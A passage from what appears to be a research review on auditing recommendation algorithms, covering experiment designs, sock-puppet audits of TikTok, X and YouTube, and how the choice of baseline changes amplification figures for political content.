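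They also describe a simple check. If the experiment is run with two identical rules, the merged list should match the normal one. A cruder design, which reserves random places for each group, fails this check. In their example with eight items, the item that should come fifth moves up to second even though the ranking rule hasn't changed. Merging isn't possible when the system shows only one item at a time, as in Weixin's promotional slots.

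### Clusters and switchbacks

A platform can also give the same treatment to items that compete with each other. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020) grouped Airbnb listings that people tended to view in the same search session. It randomised listings individually in a quarter of the groups, and assigned each of the remaining groups as a whole to treatment or control. The treatment raised guest fees for stays with long-standing hosts, and the control condition lowered them.

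Randomising listings one by one made the higher fee look more damaging than it was, because guests could switch to a similar listing with the lower fee. Holtz and colleagues attribute at least 32.60 percent of the estimated loss of bookings to this interference. In a second experiment, on the prices that Airbnb suggests to hosts, the corresponding figure was 54 percent, but the data were too noisy to rule out zero.

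Clusters are hard to build where everyone is connected. In *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces*, Su and Yan (2026) wanted to know how a change to LinkedIn's feed affects the people who post. They randomly assigned creators to two groups and placed each viewer in the group whose creators that viewer saw most. About 30 percent of interactions were still between a viewer and a creator in different groups. Excluding the creators with the most cross-group interactions removed 85 percent of all creators and barely lowered that share, because their viewers still followed other creators in both groups. Su and Yan then removed the creators with the most cross-group interactions a few at a time and reassigned the viewers after each round, which brought the share below 10 percent.

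The creators who remain aren't typical, so Su and Yan reweight the results to represent the whole site. But the procedure drops the creators with the very largest audiences at the outset, and reweighting can't make up for creators who are missing altogether. An auditor worried about how LinkedIn treats those creators would learn little from this experiment.

Where no clusters exist, a platform can switch the whole market back and forth between the two rules (a switchback), so that treated and untreated items never compete at the same moment. But thirty days of daily switching give only thirty observations, however many people use the site. Effects can also carry over from one period to the next. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, give the example of a shopper who sees a product under one algorithm and buys it under the next. *Randomization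 Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) handles this by assuming that carryover ends after a set number of periods. That assumption may hold for taxi rides, but it is a poor one when a seller leaves the site after a bad week and does not come back when the rule changes.

### When the algorithms learn from each other

All of these designs can separate the items and still let the algorithms affect each other through the training data, because platforms usually retrain both algorithms on the pooled clicks of all users. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias, since each algorithm benefits from data that the other collected.

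Brennan and colleagues' field evidence comes from a large recommender system that promoted recently published content in a random quarter of countries. Viewing of new content also rose in the untreated countries whose users had more similar tastes to those in the treated countries, apparently because the old algorithm had learned from the shared data which new items were good. Comparing treated and untreated countries would then understate the effect of the change. They acknowledge that this before-and-after comparison isn't fully rigorous evidence, and other links between similar countries might explain part of the rise.

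The bias matters to auditors because many proposals for helping newcomers involve showing them to more people and learning from the responses. If the old algorithm is also trained on those responses, newcomers do better in both groups and the proposal appears to have little effect.

Li and colleagues show that sharing data between algorithms can even make the worse one win the test. For example, an algorithm that always recommends the restaurant with the best average rating so far can permanently stop recommending a good restaurant after one unlucky early review. A rival algorithm occasionally tries other restaurants, which leads to some bad meals. When the two share data, the first learns from those trials without having to recommend the bad meals itself, so it performs better than its rival. If it then runs alone, it no longer gets that data and stays stuck on worse restaurants. In their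 mathematical model, the test picks the wrong algorithm when the worse one explores too little, but not when it explores too much.

They suggest checking the result during the normal stages of a launch. As the platform gives more traffic to the apparent winner, average performance across all users should rise. If it falls, the wrong algorithm probably won the test.

There is also some evidence that small trials favour whichever algorithm already runs the site. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes a redesign of thumbnails on a recommendation feed. Trials before each of two launches found no significant effect, but analyses after both launches found an improvement, possibly because creators had begun to adapt their images to the new format. The paper gives no figures, and other changes on the site could have contributed.

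The direct remedy is to train each algorithm only on data from its own group. Brennan and colleagues simulated this design, a clustered design, and one that splits both users and items, using 100 users and 1,000 items. In the worst cases, the ordinary trial overstated how often users accepted an algorithm's recommendations by a factor of nearly ten. All three designs reduced the error. However, an algorithm trained on less data also performs worse, and performance may drop more for one algorithm than for the other.

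A small live test by the advertising firm Dable, reported in *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the problem. One model ran alone for two days as a reference and was then compared with copies trained in other ways. The reference model's cost per click was 19.58 in local currency, compared with 9.73 for a copy trained on pooled data and 10.74 for a copy trained only on its own half of the data. Separating the data therefore brought the cost only slightly closer to the reference. The test covered one advertiser and three days of comparison, with very wide margins of error, so it can't show which approach is better.

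### What an outsider has to ask for

Nearly all of these experiments require control over which rule ranks which item for which user. Only the platform has that control, so an outside auditor needs its cooperation or a legal right to its data. An auditor who asks only for "the A/B test results" will probably get the kind of comparison that went wrong at Weixin. With more specific requests, the auditor can find the weak points of each design.

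| What the platform did | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Applied the new rule to some items | Each group's share of exposures, and who saw its items | Half of the items get well over half of the exposures |
| Created sealed markets | How many rivals an item faces there and on the full site | Items face far fewer rivals than usual |
| Merged two rankings | A run with two identical rules | The merged list differs from the normal one |
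| Randomised clusters | The share of interactions that cross between groups, and a profile of excluded providers | The providers at issue are mostly among those excluded |
| Switched the whole market | The length of each period, and results by time since the switch | The effect keeps growing or shrinking within a period |
| Tested algorithms that learn | Whether they share training data, and results at each stage of the launch | Overall performance falls as the apparent winner gets more traffic |

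An auditor may not need a new experiment, because platforms already run ordinary trials on providers and Zhan and colleagues' correction can work from the logs of those trials. For each slot, the logs have to record the candidates the system considered, which of them had the new rule, which one the system showed and how the user responded. The auditor also needs to know which group each provider belongs to, since a rule that is harmless on average can still move exposure from one group to another.

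## What can fake accounts reveal about a personalised feed?

An auditor who can't get logs or experiments from a platform can still use sock puppets, which are accounts the auditor runs as though they belonged to ordinary users, recording what the platform shows them. An auditor can use many sock puppets to imitate users with different interests and study how the feed responds to each kind of user, without recruiting anyone or asking for the company's help.

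A feed responds to an account's whole history, so a small difference between two fake accounts can grow. If they differ in one way on Monday, they may see and react to different videos all week and differ in many ways by Friday. Auditors therefore put much of their work into controlling each account's history.

### Building a puppet

TikTok infers where a phone is and suspends accounts it suspects are bots. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) audited political videos on TikTok in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, published in *Nature*. They gave each account its own Samsung phone, faked the phone's GPS position and routed its traffic through a server with a matching location. They ran the servers themselves because TikTok might have recognised the addresses of a commercial service. After each week, they factory-reset the phones and started again with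 new accounts.

A new account has no record of interests, so the auditor has to create one. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, searched TikTok for a topic such as cooking and had each fake account watch 25 of the results. The account then scrolled through 200 videos on the For You page, TikTok's personalised home screen feed. It watched every video on the chosen topic to the end and skipped the others within two seconds.

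The next step is to check that the training worked. For the cooking puppet, 44.5 percent of those 200 videos were about cooking, compared with 8.5 percent for an untrained account. For sports betting, the figures were 44.5 and 1.5 percent.

A fake account trained on a topic may still see little of it. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) trained eight accounts on videos about climate change, four on each side of the argument. Over the next 15 days, the accounts came across only six climate videos. They also watched any cooking videos that turned up, and cooking gradually took over their feeds. The researchers see signs that TikTok suppresses such topics, and they may be right. But six videos are too few to show whether the feed favours one side of the climate argument, and the researchers left climate change out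 of that part of their analysis.

Recording the feed can also change it, because TikTok treats watching and skipping as signals. Ibrahim and colleagues had their puppets watch each recommended video for up to ten seconds, whatever it was about. Kaplan and colleagues found a way to request an account's next 200 videos from TikTok's servers without reporting whether the account watched them, which gave them a snapshot of the feed.

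Auditors then have to label the videos, and there are usually too many to label by hand. Kaplan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI language model, and checked its labels against those of four human raters. It missed about one cooking video in five. The same model also selected which videos the fake accounts watched, so the accounts skipped the cooking videos it missed, and the labelling errors affected their training.

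Finally, the auditor needs to know how much two feeds differ by chance. Kaplan and colleagues measured this by cloning one account four times. For each clone, they took recorded messages in which the app reports what a puppet has watched, altered them to look as if they came from a new account, and resent them to TikTok. They then took a snapshot of each feed. The clones' shares of cooking videos did not differ significantly from one another or from the original's, and all were far above those of three untrained accounts. If the clones' feeds had varied widely, a similar gap between two differently treated accounts could have been due to chance.

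### Does the "Not Interested" button work?

An auditor can also take cloned accounts, which share the same history, and treat them differently. TikTok users can mark a video as "Not Interested", but they have to open the share menu or press and hold the video to find the option. Some complain that it doesn't stop unwanted videos.

Kaplan and colleagues first tested six clones of an account trained on cooking. Two clones kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two watched each one and then marked it "Not Interested". Over the next 200 videos per account, cooking made up 30.5 percent of the feed for the clones that kept watching, 16 percent for those that skipped and 4.75 percent for those that used "Not Interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from that of an untrained account.

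Kaplan and colleagues then ran five experiments on each of three topics. After 200 videos of skipping or using the button, one account of each kind went back to watching the topic while its twin kept rejecting it. They counted a "relapse" if the account that went back received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin.

| Topic | Runs in which the button worked better than skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after using the button |
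|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button therefore has an effect, usually a larger one than skipping. The effect may be stronger than these results suggest, since the puppets watched each video before rejecting it, and watching a video normally leads to more like it. Whether a relapse is a fault depends on the user. Someone who takes up cooking again will welcome the recipes, but someone trying to stop gambling may watch one betting video in a weak moment and then get many more.

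Each relapse comparison involves only one account and its twin. The significance test treats the 200 videos in a feed as independent, which they aren't, so any single run could be a fluke. The overall difference is more convincing, with relapses in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and 5 of 15 after using the button. The puppets also behaved more consistently than most people do. They rejected every video they recognised as on the topic, and they never showed interest in a new topic that could have displaced the old one. Kaplan and colleagues accept that the button can have a measurable effect and still disappoint the people who use it.

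### Partisan videos on TikTok

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether TikTok treated new Democratic and Republican users alike before the 2024 US presidential election. Every week from April 30 to early November, they created 21 accounts, three for each of seven conditions, for a total of 567 runs over 27 weeks. Six of the conditions combined Democratic or Republican training with a location in New York, Texas or Georgia. The seventh used untrained accounts in Georgia.

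For the training stage, the researchers paired Democratic and Republican channels that had similar numbers of followers and likes. Each puppet watched up to 50 recent videos from each of eight channels on its side, for one minute per video. After a day of inactivity, it spent six days on the For You page, watching ten videos an hour.

The researchers kept 323 of the 567 runs. TikTok suspended some accounts, and other phones lost their connection. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's account of the project, describes a period in July and August when the Texas phones went offline and nobody was available to fix them. The researchers matched Democratic and Republican puppets from the same state and week, and kept a pair only if both had watched at least 150 videos. The plan they registered before analysing the data had set the minimum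 at 500, but they had overestimated how much the puppets would watch. Lowering the minimum was sensible, although changing it after registering the plan gave them some choice over which runs to keep.

The puppets in these runs watched 284,093 recommended videos, of which 176,252 were unique. The researchers could get English transcripts for 40,264 of them, and three language models labelled each transcript as supporting a party, attacking one or neither. Republican-trained accounts received about 11.5 percent more content favouring their own side than Democratic-trained accounts did. (The paper's abstract gives 11.5, but its results section gives 11.8.) Democratic-trained accounts received about 7.5 percent more content favouring the other side.

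Attacks on the account's own party make up most of that second gap. Among partisan videos, attacks on Democrats made up 14.2 percent of what Democratic accounts saw, while attacks on Republicans made up 5.8 percent of what Republican accounts saw. Praise for the other party was rare in both feeds, at 2.9 and 2.3 percent respectively. Democratic accounts therefore saw about twice the share of opposing content, so the 7.5 percent must be a difference in percentage points. Opposing videos were concentrated on immigration, crime and foreign policy for Democratic accounts, and on abortion for Republican ones.

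The feeds leaned Republican by more than the videos' popularity would predict. The researchers built models (48 according to the main text, 39 according to the methods section) that picked videos at random but gave better odds to those with more likes, plays, comments or followers. Some models also favoured recent videos. The researchers then calculated the partisan balance each model would produce, as the share of Republican-aligned videos minus the share of Democratic-aligned ones. The real feeds leaned Republican by about 0.2 on this scale, far more than any of the models, and many models leaned Democratic. Republican-aligned videos did lead on some measures of engagement, but on a combined measure that lead would have had to be 9.4 times as large to explain the result.

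This is good evidence against an explanation based on public popularity counts, but it doesn't settle what caused the skew. TikTok knows how long people watch each video but doesn't publish that data. The models were also limited to videos the puppets had already seen, so they can't show what else TikTok had available to recommend. Ibrahim and colleagues say the cause could be the algorithm's rules, the supply of videos or something else.

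The training might also have contributed. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican channels were more often independent creators. If TikTok groups viewers by the kind of creator they watch, the two sets of puppets differed in more than party. The Republican training videos also contained somewhat more attacks, though the difference was not statistically significant. The share of attacks a puppet saw in training did not predict the share in its recommendations.

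In a survey of 1,008 American TikTok users, Republicans were more likely to report seeing more content from their own side over the past year. This seems to match the results from the fake accounts, but it is weak support. The sample was 55 percent Republican and unusually well educated. The question also covered the 12 months from March 2024, which included Donald Trump's election victory and return to office, so users may have noticed a change in the news more than a bias in the feed.

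### A later audit with a different answer

Pecher and colleagues ran 68 accounts on TikTok's website in September 2025 and January 2026. They used a language model, GPT-4.1, to classify whether each video matched the account's interests, based on the video's description and transcript. If the video matched, the account played it in full, liked it and bookmarked it.

Accounts trained on one side of US politics mostly received videos from that side, and the number of matching videos did not differ significantly between left-trained and right-trained accounts. With four accounts on each side, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. Another four accounts, trained equally on both sides, received mostly left-leaning videos. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning), their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8 over nine days.

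This looks like the opposite of what Ibrahim and colleagues found, but the two audits differ in several ways. Ibrahim and colleagues ran theirs before the election. The other took place a year into the new presidency, and Pecher and colleagues point out that events by then may have made videos critical of the government more popular. One audit used the phone app and the other used the website. In the earlier audit, the puppets watched every recommended video for the same few seconds, so a Democratic puppet could not skip attacks on Democrats to make TikTok show fewer of them.

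The mixed accounts in the later audit had a different problem, because they liked every political video that took a side. Suppose the feed happens to start with 85 left-leaning videos and 15 right-leaning ones. The account likes all 100, so TikTok receives 85 signals of interest in the left and 15 in the right. These likes could amplify a lean caused by that week's news, even if the algorithm did not itself favour either side.

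Pecher and colleagues also show how much an audit's result depends on its design. They trained one group of accounts on both cooking and US politics, and another on politics alone. Both groups then watched cooking and political videos whenever these appeared. Cooking dominated the first group's feeds, even after a second round of political training. Politics rose to between 60 and 80 percent of the second group's feeds. An auditor who ran only one group would have concluded that TikTok either steers people away from politics or floods them with it, depending on the group.

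Older studies of YouTube disagree in similar ways. Pecher and colleagues note that early audits found its recommendations leading viewers towards extreme videos, while more recent ones found them leading towards the mainstream. Reports of sock-puppet audits should therefore always state how the accounts were trained, how they behaved and when the audit ran.

### One behaviour, several profiles

None of these audits can show whether a platform responds to who a user is or to what the user does. Real 25-year-olds and 55-year-olds like different posts, so a difference between their feeds could come from their birth dates or from the posts they like.

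Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, separated the two on the social network X. They wrote 14 personas based on US census data and Pew Research Center surveys, each specifying a person's age, gender, home city, race, education and political views. Acting as each persona, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o read posts and chose whether to like each one, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

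Each persona ran 80 accounts. Twenty displayed the persona's own details. Twenty more displayed a different age, another 20 a different gender and the last 20 a different location, while the description given to the language model stayed the same. The effect they wanted to estimate is

E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Y is some feature of the feed, such as the share of toxic posts, and E means its average. The two versions of the profile are s₁ and s₀, for instance one with a birth date that makes the user 55 and one that makes the user 25. The rule by which the account reacts to posts is π, and it is the same in both terms. Comparing real people, or puppets with a separate script for each type, usually gives

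E[Y | s₁, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₀]

in which the behaviour changes along with the profile.

Even with π held fixed, the accounts can act differently. If X shows the "55-year-old" slightly different posts on the first day, the persona has different posts to like, and the feeds can drift further apart. The estimate should include this drift, and does, because a real user's feed would drift too. But it measures how X treats somebody who behaves like a particular 25-year-old under an older person's birth date, not how X treats real 55-year-olds.

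The 1,120 accounts ran from election day, November 5, to November 28, 2024. Each had eight sessions a day of about ten minutes, half on the algorithmic For You feed and half on the Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The researchers measured how much larger each type of content's share was in the For You feed than in the Following feed, then checked whether changing the profile altered that gap.

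Changing the profile made almost no difference when averaged over all the personas. The researchers tested three profile changes on six types of content, and two of the 18 results passed the usual threshold for significance. An older displayed age widened the gap for toxic posts by 0.80 percentage points, and a more urban location narrowed the gap for polarising posts by 1.60 points. Neither result remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

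Estimating the effects separately for each persona gave different results from averaging across personas. Of 252 estimates (14 personas, three changes and six types of content), 26 were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance alone. For every type of content, a joint test rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero. The pattern was clearest for left-leaning posts, which had seven significant effects for individual personas but no significant average effect.

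Effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If displaying a man's name raises the share of left-leaning posts by two points for one persona and lowers it by two points for another, the average effect is zero, even though the name changed what X showed both personas. The averaged analysis could also miss effects because it coded a displayed age as higher or lower than the persona's own, which assumes that the two changes have opposite effects. If a mismatch in either direction between displayed age and behaviour made the feed more toxic, the increases would largely cancel out.

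These results suggest that X's feed responds to profiles, but they don't reliably show which users it treats worse. With 20 accounts in each group, any single result among the 26 could be due to chance, and Morosini and colleagues present this part of the work as exploratory. The lack of an average gender effect is also hard to interpret. X asks for a birth date but would have to guess gender from the display name, and an outsider can't tell whether it does.

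The data also come from an old system. The paper dates from July 2026, but its accounts ran before even the 2025 version of X's code that Bekavac and Mayer traced. The method should still be useful once the findings are out of date, because an auditor can run the same personas again after each change to the system.

### New accounts, lost accounts and wrong labels

The fake accounts in these audits were all new. Those in the *Nature* study lasted a week, Pecher and colleagues' up to 16 days, and Morosini and colleagues' just over three weeks. The audits are therefore evidence of how feeds treat new users. A platform knows little about a new account except its profile and first few choices, so both may affect the feed more than they would after five years of use.

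Fake accounts run by language models are less predictable than scripted ones, but not necessarily more lifelike. Morosini and colleagues told theirs to take at least one action every five posts, so that X would have behaviour to base its personalisation on. They argue that a comparison between profiles needs only behaviour that is consistent and realistic enough to trigger personalisation. This is reasonable when comparing two profiles of the same persona, but less so when measuring the overall level of toxic posts in the feed, which may depend on which posts GPT-4o liked.

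Losing accounts can bias a comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues dropped 43 percent of their runs, and their data collection ended when TikTok stepped up its bot detection after November 11, 2024. If TikTok had suspended heavy viewers of political attacks more readily than other accounts, the surviving accounts would have understated how many attacks such viewers see. Matching accounts in pairs keeps the numbers equal but can't restore the missing feeds. Pecher and colleagues lost no accounts to bans, and Morosini and colleagues found no evidence that losses differed between profiles. Auditors should routinely report how many accounts they started with and whether losses differed between conditions.

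Recording many videos does not make up for using few accounts. In *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) recorded 217,064 unique videos around the 2024 election with about 200 accounts. For a claim about how TikTok treats accounts with a given interest, the sample size is closer to 200 than to 217,064, because one early recommendation can shape everything an account sees later.

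Labelling errors distort an audit most when they affect one side more than the other. Suppose a Republican account and a Democratic account are each shown 100 videos that favour their own party. If the labelling model recognises 95 of the Republican videos but only 85 of the Democratic ones, the audit will show a Republican advantage that doesn't exist. The model's overall accuracy could still be high, so auditors need to check the error rate for each side separately.

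Missing labels raise a similar worry. In the *Nature* study, only 23 percent of the unique videos had transcripts. The researchers had people label a sample of 2,000 videos without transcripts from each side's feeds. Fewer of these were political, but the political ones divided between the parties much as those with transcripts did. The missing transcripts are therefore unlikely to have produced the skew.

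### The videos that never appeared

A fake account records what one user sees. The *Nature* study can therefore show that Democratic accounts were shown many videos attacking Democrats, but not which videos TikTok would otherwise have shown them, because the auditor sees only the videos that TikTok chose.

It also can't show whether Democratic creators as a group lost viewers. That depends on how often TikTok recommended their videos to real users, most of whom are not 22 to 24 years old, newly registered and interested only in one party's politics. If a creator's videos disappear from the feeds of all 21 puppets in a given week, the creator may have lost most of their audience or gained a larger one among older users in Ohio. To find out which, an auditor needs the creator's own viewing figures, records from a representative group of users or the platform's logs.

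## How can the algorithm's effect be separated from its users' choices?

An auditor who uses records from real users doesn't have to worry about how realistic a fake account is, but real people choose much of what they see. If half of someone's feed is about football, the auditor can't tell from the feed alone whether the platform is pushing football or the person has spent months watching it.

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) lists studies that found that the ranked feed on Twitter, now X, favoured right-leaning, low-credibility, emotional or toxic posts. "Favoured" here means that the feed contained more of these posts than some alternative, called the baseline. Using a different baseline can reverse the finding.

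### One feed, three baselines

Auditors often express the comparison as amplification:

amplification = (rate in the algorithmic feed / rate in the baseline − 1) × 100%

Suppose 30 of every 100 posts in a user's feed are political.

| Baseline | Political posts per 100 | Amplification | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's chronological feed | 20 | +50% | What changes if the user turns ranking off |
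| Posts picked at random from the whole site | 5 | +500% | How far the feed departs from what people post |
| Posts the user would find without recommendations | 45 | −33% | Whether the feed is more political than the user's own choices |

All three figures are correct, so a critic of the platform could quote the second while the platform's lawyers quote the third. In *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) ask auditors to specify an intervention, an outcome, and a metric that turns the outcome into a number. The claim that "the algorithm amplifies politics by 50 percent" leaves out the intervention, which here is turning ranking off.

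A popularity ranking is a variant of the random baseline. Ibrahim and colleagues used one to test whether likes and plays could explain the partisan skew in their TikTok feeds. But the algorithm partly determines popularity, since a video that TikTok shows to more people collects more likes. A popularity baseline can therefore hide some of the effect the auditor is looking for.

Fake accounts make other baselines possible. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) compares each bot's feed with the same bot's early feed, before TikTok had detected its interest, and with the feeds of bots that had a different interest. The second comparison can exaggerate amplification because topics compete for space. Suppose 10 in 100 videos in a new account's feed are about gaming, and a gaming bot later gets 40. Measured against the early feed, amplification is 300 percent. But if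 food videos fill half of a food bot's feed, it may contain only 5 gaming videos, and amplification measured against that feed is 700 percent.

### Twitter's chronological control group

An experiment inside Twitter made the amplification ratio well known. When the company introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of users on the old one, which showed posts and retweets from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed.

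The study measured reach, the number of people who saw at least one post from a given set. Because the two groups differed in size, it compared the proportion of each group that was reached. If 600 of 10,000 control users and 3,600 of 40,000 ranked-feed users saw a party's posts, the proportions are 6 and 9 percent, so the amplification is 50 percent.

The researchers applied this method to posts by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167 percent for the Conservatives and 43 percent for the Liberals. In Britain it was 176 percent for the Conservatives and 112 percent for Labour. The researchers found no significant difference in Germany, and no evidence that ranking favoured far-left or far-right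 parties over moderate ones.

But when they calculated amplification for each politician separately, it had no significant association with party. Both results can hold because a party's reach counts each person only once. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and ranking raises every politician's audience from 10 people to 20. In the first party, both politicians start with the same 10 viewers and end up with 20 different ones each, so the party's reach goes from 10 to 40. In the second, they start with 10 different viewers each and end up sharing the same 20, so the party's reach stays at 20. Each politician's amplification is 100 percent, but the first party's is 300 percent and the second's is zero. The party figure is more relevant to a claim about what voters see, and the individual figure is more relevant to a politician's complaint of unfair treatment.

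### Why a chronological feed isn't neutral

Twitter's ranked feed differed from the chronological one in which posts it included and how it ordered them. A user in the control group could see a politician's post only by following the politician or someone who retweeted it. The ranked feed also added posts from accounts the user didn't follow. An amplification of 50 percent could therefore come from moving some posts up, adding new ones, or both. To separate the two effects, an auditor would need a third feed that ranks only posts from followed accounts.

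A newest-first feed also follows a ranking rule, one that favors accounts that post often. An outlet that posts 60 times a day takes up to 60 places in a follower's feed, while a friend who posts once takes one. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), by Milli and colleagues, compares the ranked and chronological feeds of the same Twitter users. News outlets were much more dominant in the chronological feeds, which were also more open to spam. An auditor could interpret the difference in news as the algorithm suppressing it or as the chronological feed over-representing it.

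*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed these data, which are from February 2023. The account of Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 participants and the ranked feeds of 179, an amplification of 90 percent. The *New York Times* appeared in 56 chronological feeds and at most 34 ranked ones.

Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from ranking than left-leaning ones, whichever party the participant supported. That advantage disappeared when Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for posting style, verification status and attention from Musk. They conclude that right-leaning accounts probably benefited from behavior such as posting more agitating content, and not necessarily from their politics. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the result was politically even-handed. If Musk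 replied mostly to right-leaning accounts and his replies raised their visibility, then controlling for his attention removes part of a political advantage from the estimate. The researchers describe their work as an account of users' experience, not a strict causal assessment.

Another problem with the follow list is that the user may have discovered some of those accounts through the algorithm. Morosini and colleagues, whose AI-run accounts browsed both of X's feeds, had to assume that browsing one feed didn't affect the other. Yet the accounts could follow authors they found in the ranked feed, whose posts would then appear in the chronological one. Amplification of left-leaning posts was −21.7 percent on the first day and −6.2 percent over the first week, after which it stabilised. Morosini and colleagues argue that continued contamination would have kept pushing the estimates towards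 zero. That is reassuring about the later weeks, but the estimates would also level off if the accounts had done most of their following in the first week.

### What does YouTube add to a viewer's own choices?

YouTube lets people search, subscribe and follow links from elsewhere, so an auditor might compare its recommendations with what viewers choose for themselves. Most sock-puppet audits don't make that comparison. The largest of these, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), trained 100,000 puppets on 100 videos each, all from one of five ideological groups ranging from very left to very right. It recorded each puppet's homepage, then had the puppet follow "up next" recommendations through a trail of 20 videos.

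The top homepage recommendation came from the puppet's own ideological group 58.0 percent of the time for very-left puppets and 65.5 percent for very-right ones. The share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2 percent at the start of the trail to a peak of 2.5 percent. Although this share was small, 36.1 percent of the puppets encountered at least one such recommendation. The like-minded videos barely became more extreme. Those that very-right puppets watched moved from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1.

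These figures don't show how much of a real person's partisan viewing YouTube causes, because somebody who ignored every recommendation might watch videos that are just as partisan. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, built a design around this objection. They started from the browsing records of a panel of Americans and selected 125 viewers, 93 of them with a taste for far-right videos and the rest centrist. For each viewer, the experiment ran as follows:

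1. Four bots, each logged in to its own account, watched the same 60 videos that the real person had watched, in the same order.
2. One bot, the control, went on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three followed recommendations only. One always took the "up next" video, one picked at random from the sidebar and one picked at random from the homepage.

All four accounts looked alike to YouTube at the end of the first step. The researchers then calculated

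preference = partisanship of the control bot's videos − partisanship of the recommendation-following bot's videos

A positive value means the real person watched more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied. The average value was positive for all three rules, at 0.029 for "up next", 0.016 for the sidebar and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale where scores above 0.16 count as far right. It was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in a person's history. Another experiment on far-left viewers gave similar results.

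However, the control bot follows videos that a real person chose while YouTube was recommending things, so its path doesn't show what someone would watch without recommendations. Haroon and colleagues cite an estimate that over 70 percent of what people watch on YouTube comes from its recommendations. The experiment therefore compares a mixture of human choice and algorithm with the algorithm alone. If recommendations gave somebody a taste for far-right channels two years earlier, the later viewing still counts as that person's preference in this design.

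Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured how quickly recommendations adjust when a viewer's taste changes, which they call the forgetting time. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. After roughly 30 more videos, the sidebar was indistinguishable from a centrist's. The homepage became neutral on average at about the same point, but a few far-right videos were still appearing there after 90. When bots had watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the sidebar adjusted just as fast and the homepage more slowly. Someone who watches three videos a day would take ten days to watch 30, but the bots watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days, and the researchers can't rule out that YouTube would respond differently at normal speed.

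The two studies can both be right, because recommendations can match a viewer's politics and still be milder than the viewer's own choices. Haroon and colleagues' very-right puppets had watched only very-right videos, yet such videos made up just 48 percent of the first eight recommendations on their homepages. If problematic channels supply 2.5 percent of recommendations, that is a reduction for someone whose own choices would include 10 percent such videos, but an increase for someone who would never have looked for one.

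The results differ on one point. Very-right puppets received a larger share of very-right videos at the end of the trail than at the start, while the counterfactual bots showed no trend over their 60 videos. The puppets were logged out and watched every training video for 30 seconds, whereas the bots were logged in and copied the proportions of real viewing times. The difference in login status might explain the discrepancy, since Hosseinmardi and colleagues found in tests that YouTube recommends differently to logged-out browsers.

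### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Bots can't show whether a feed changes people's minds, so researchers need human participants. They can run such an experiment without the platform's help if it lets users choose between feeds. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, using X's separate tabs for its algorithmic and chronological feeds. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023, and 4,965 completed the experiment. Before it began, 76 percent had been using the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the feeds, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and then surveyed them. About 85 percent said they had complied always or most of the time.

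This was really two experiments, one on turning the algorithm on and one on turning it off. The figures are percentages.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority for inflation, immigration and crime | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
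| Negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

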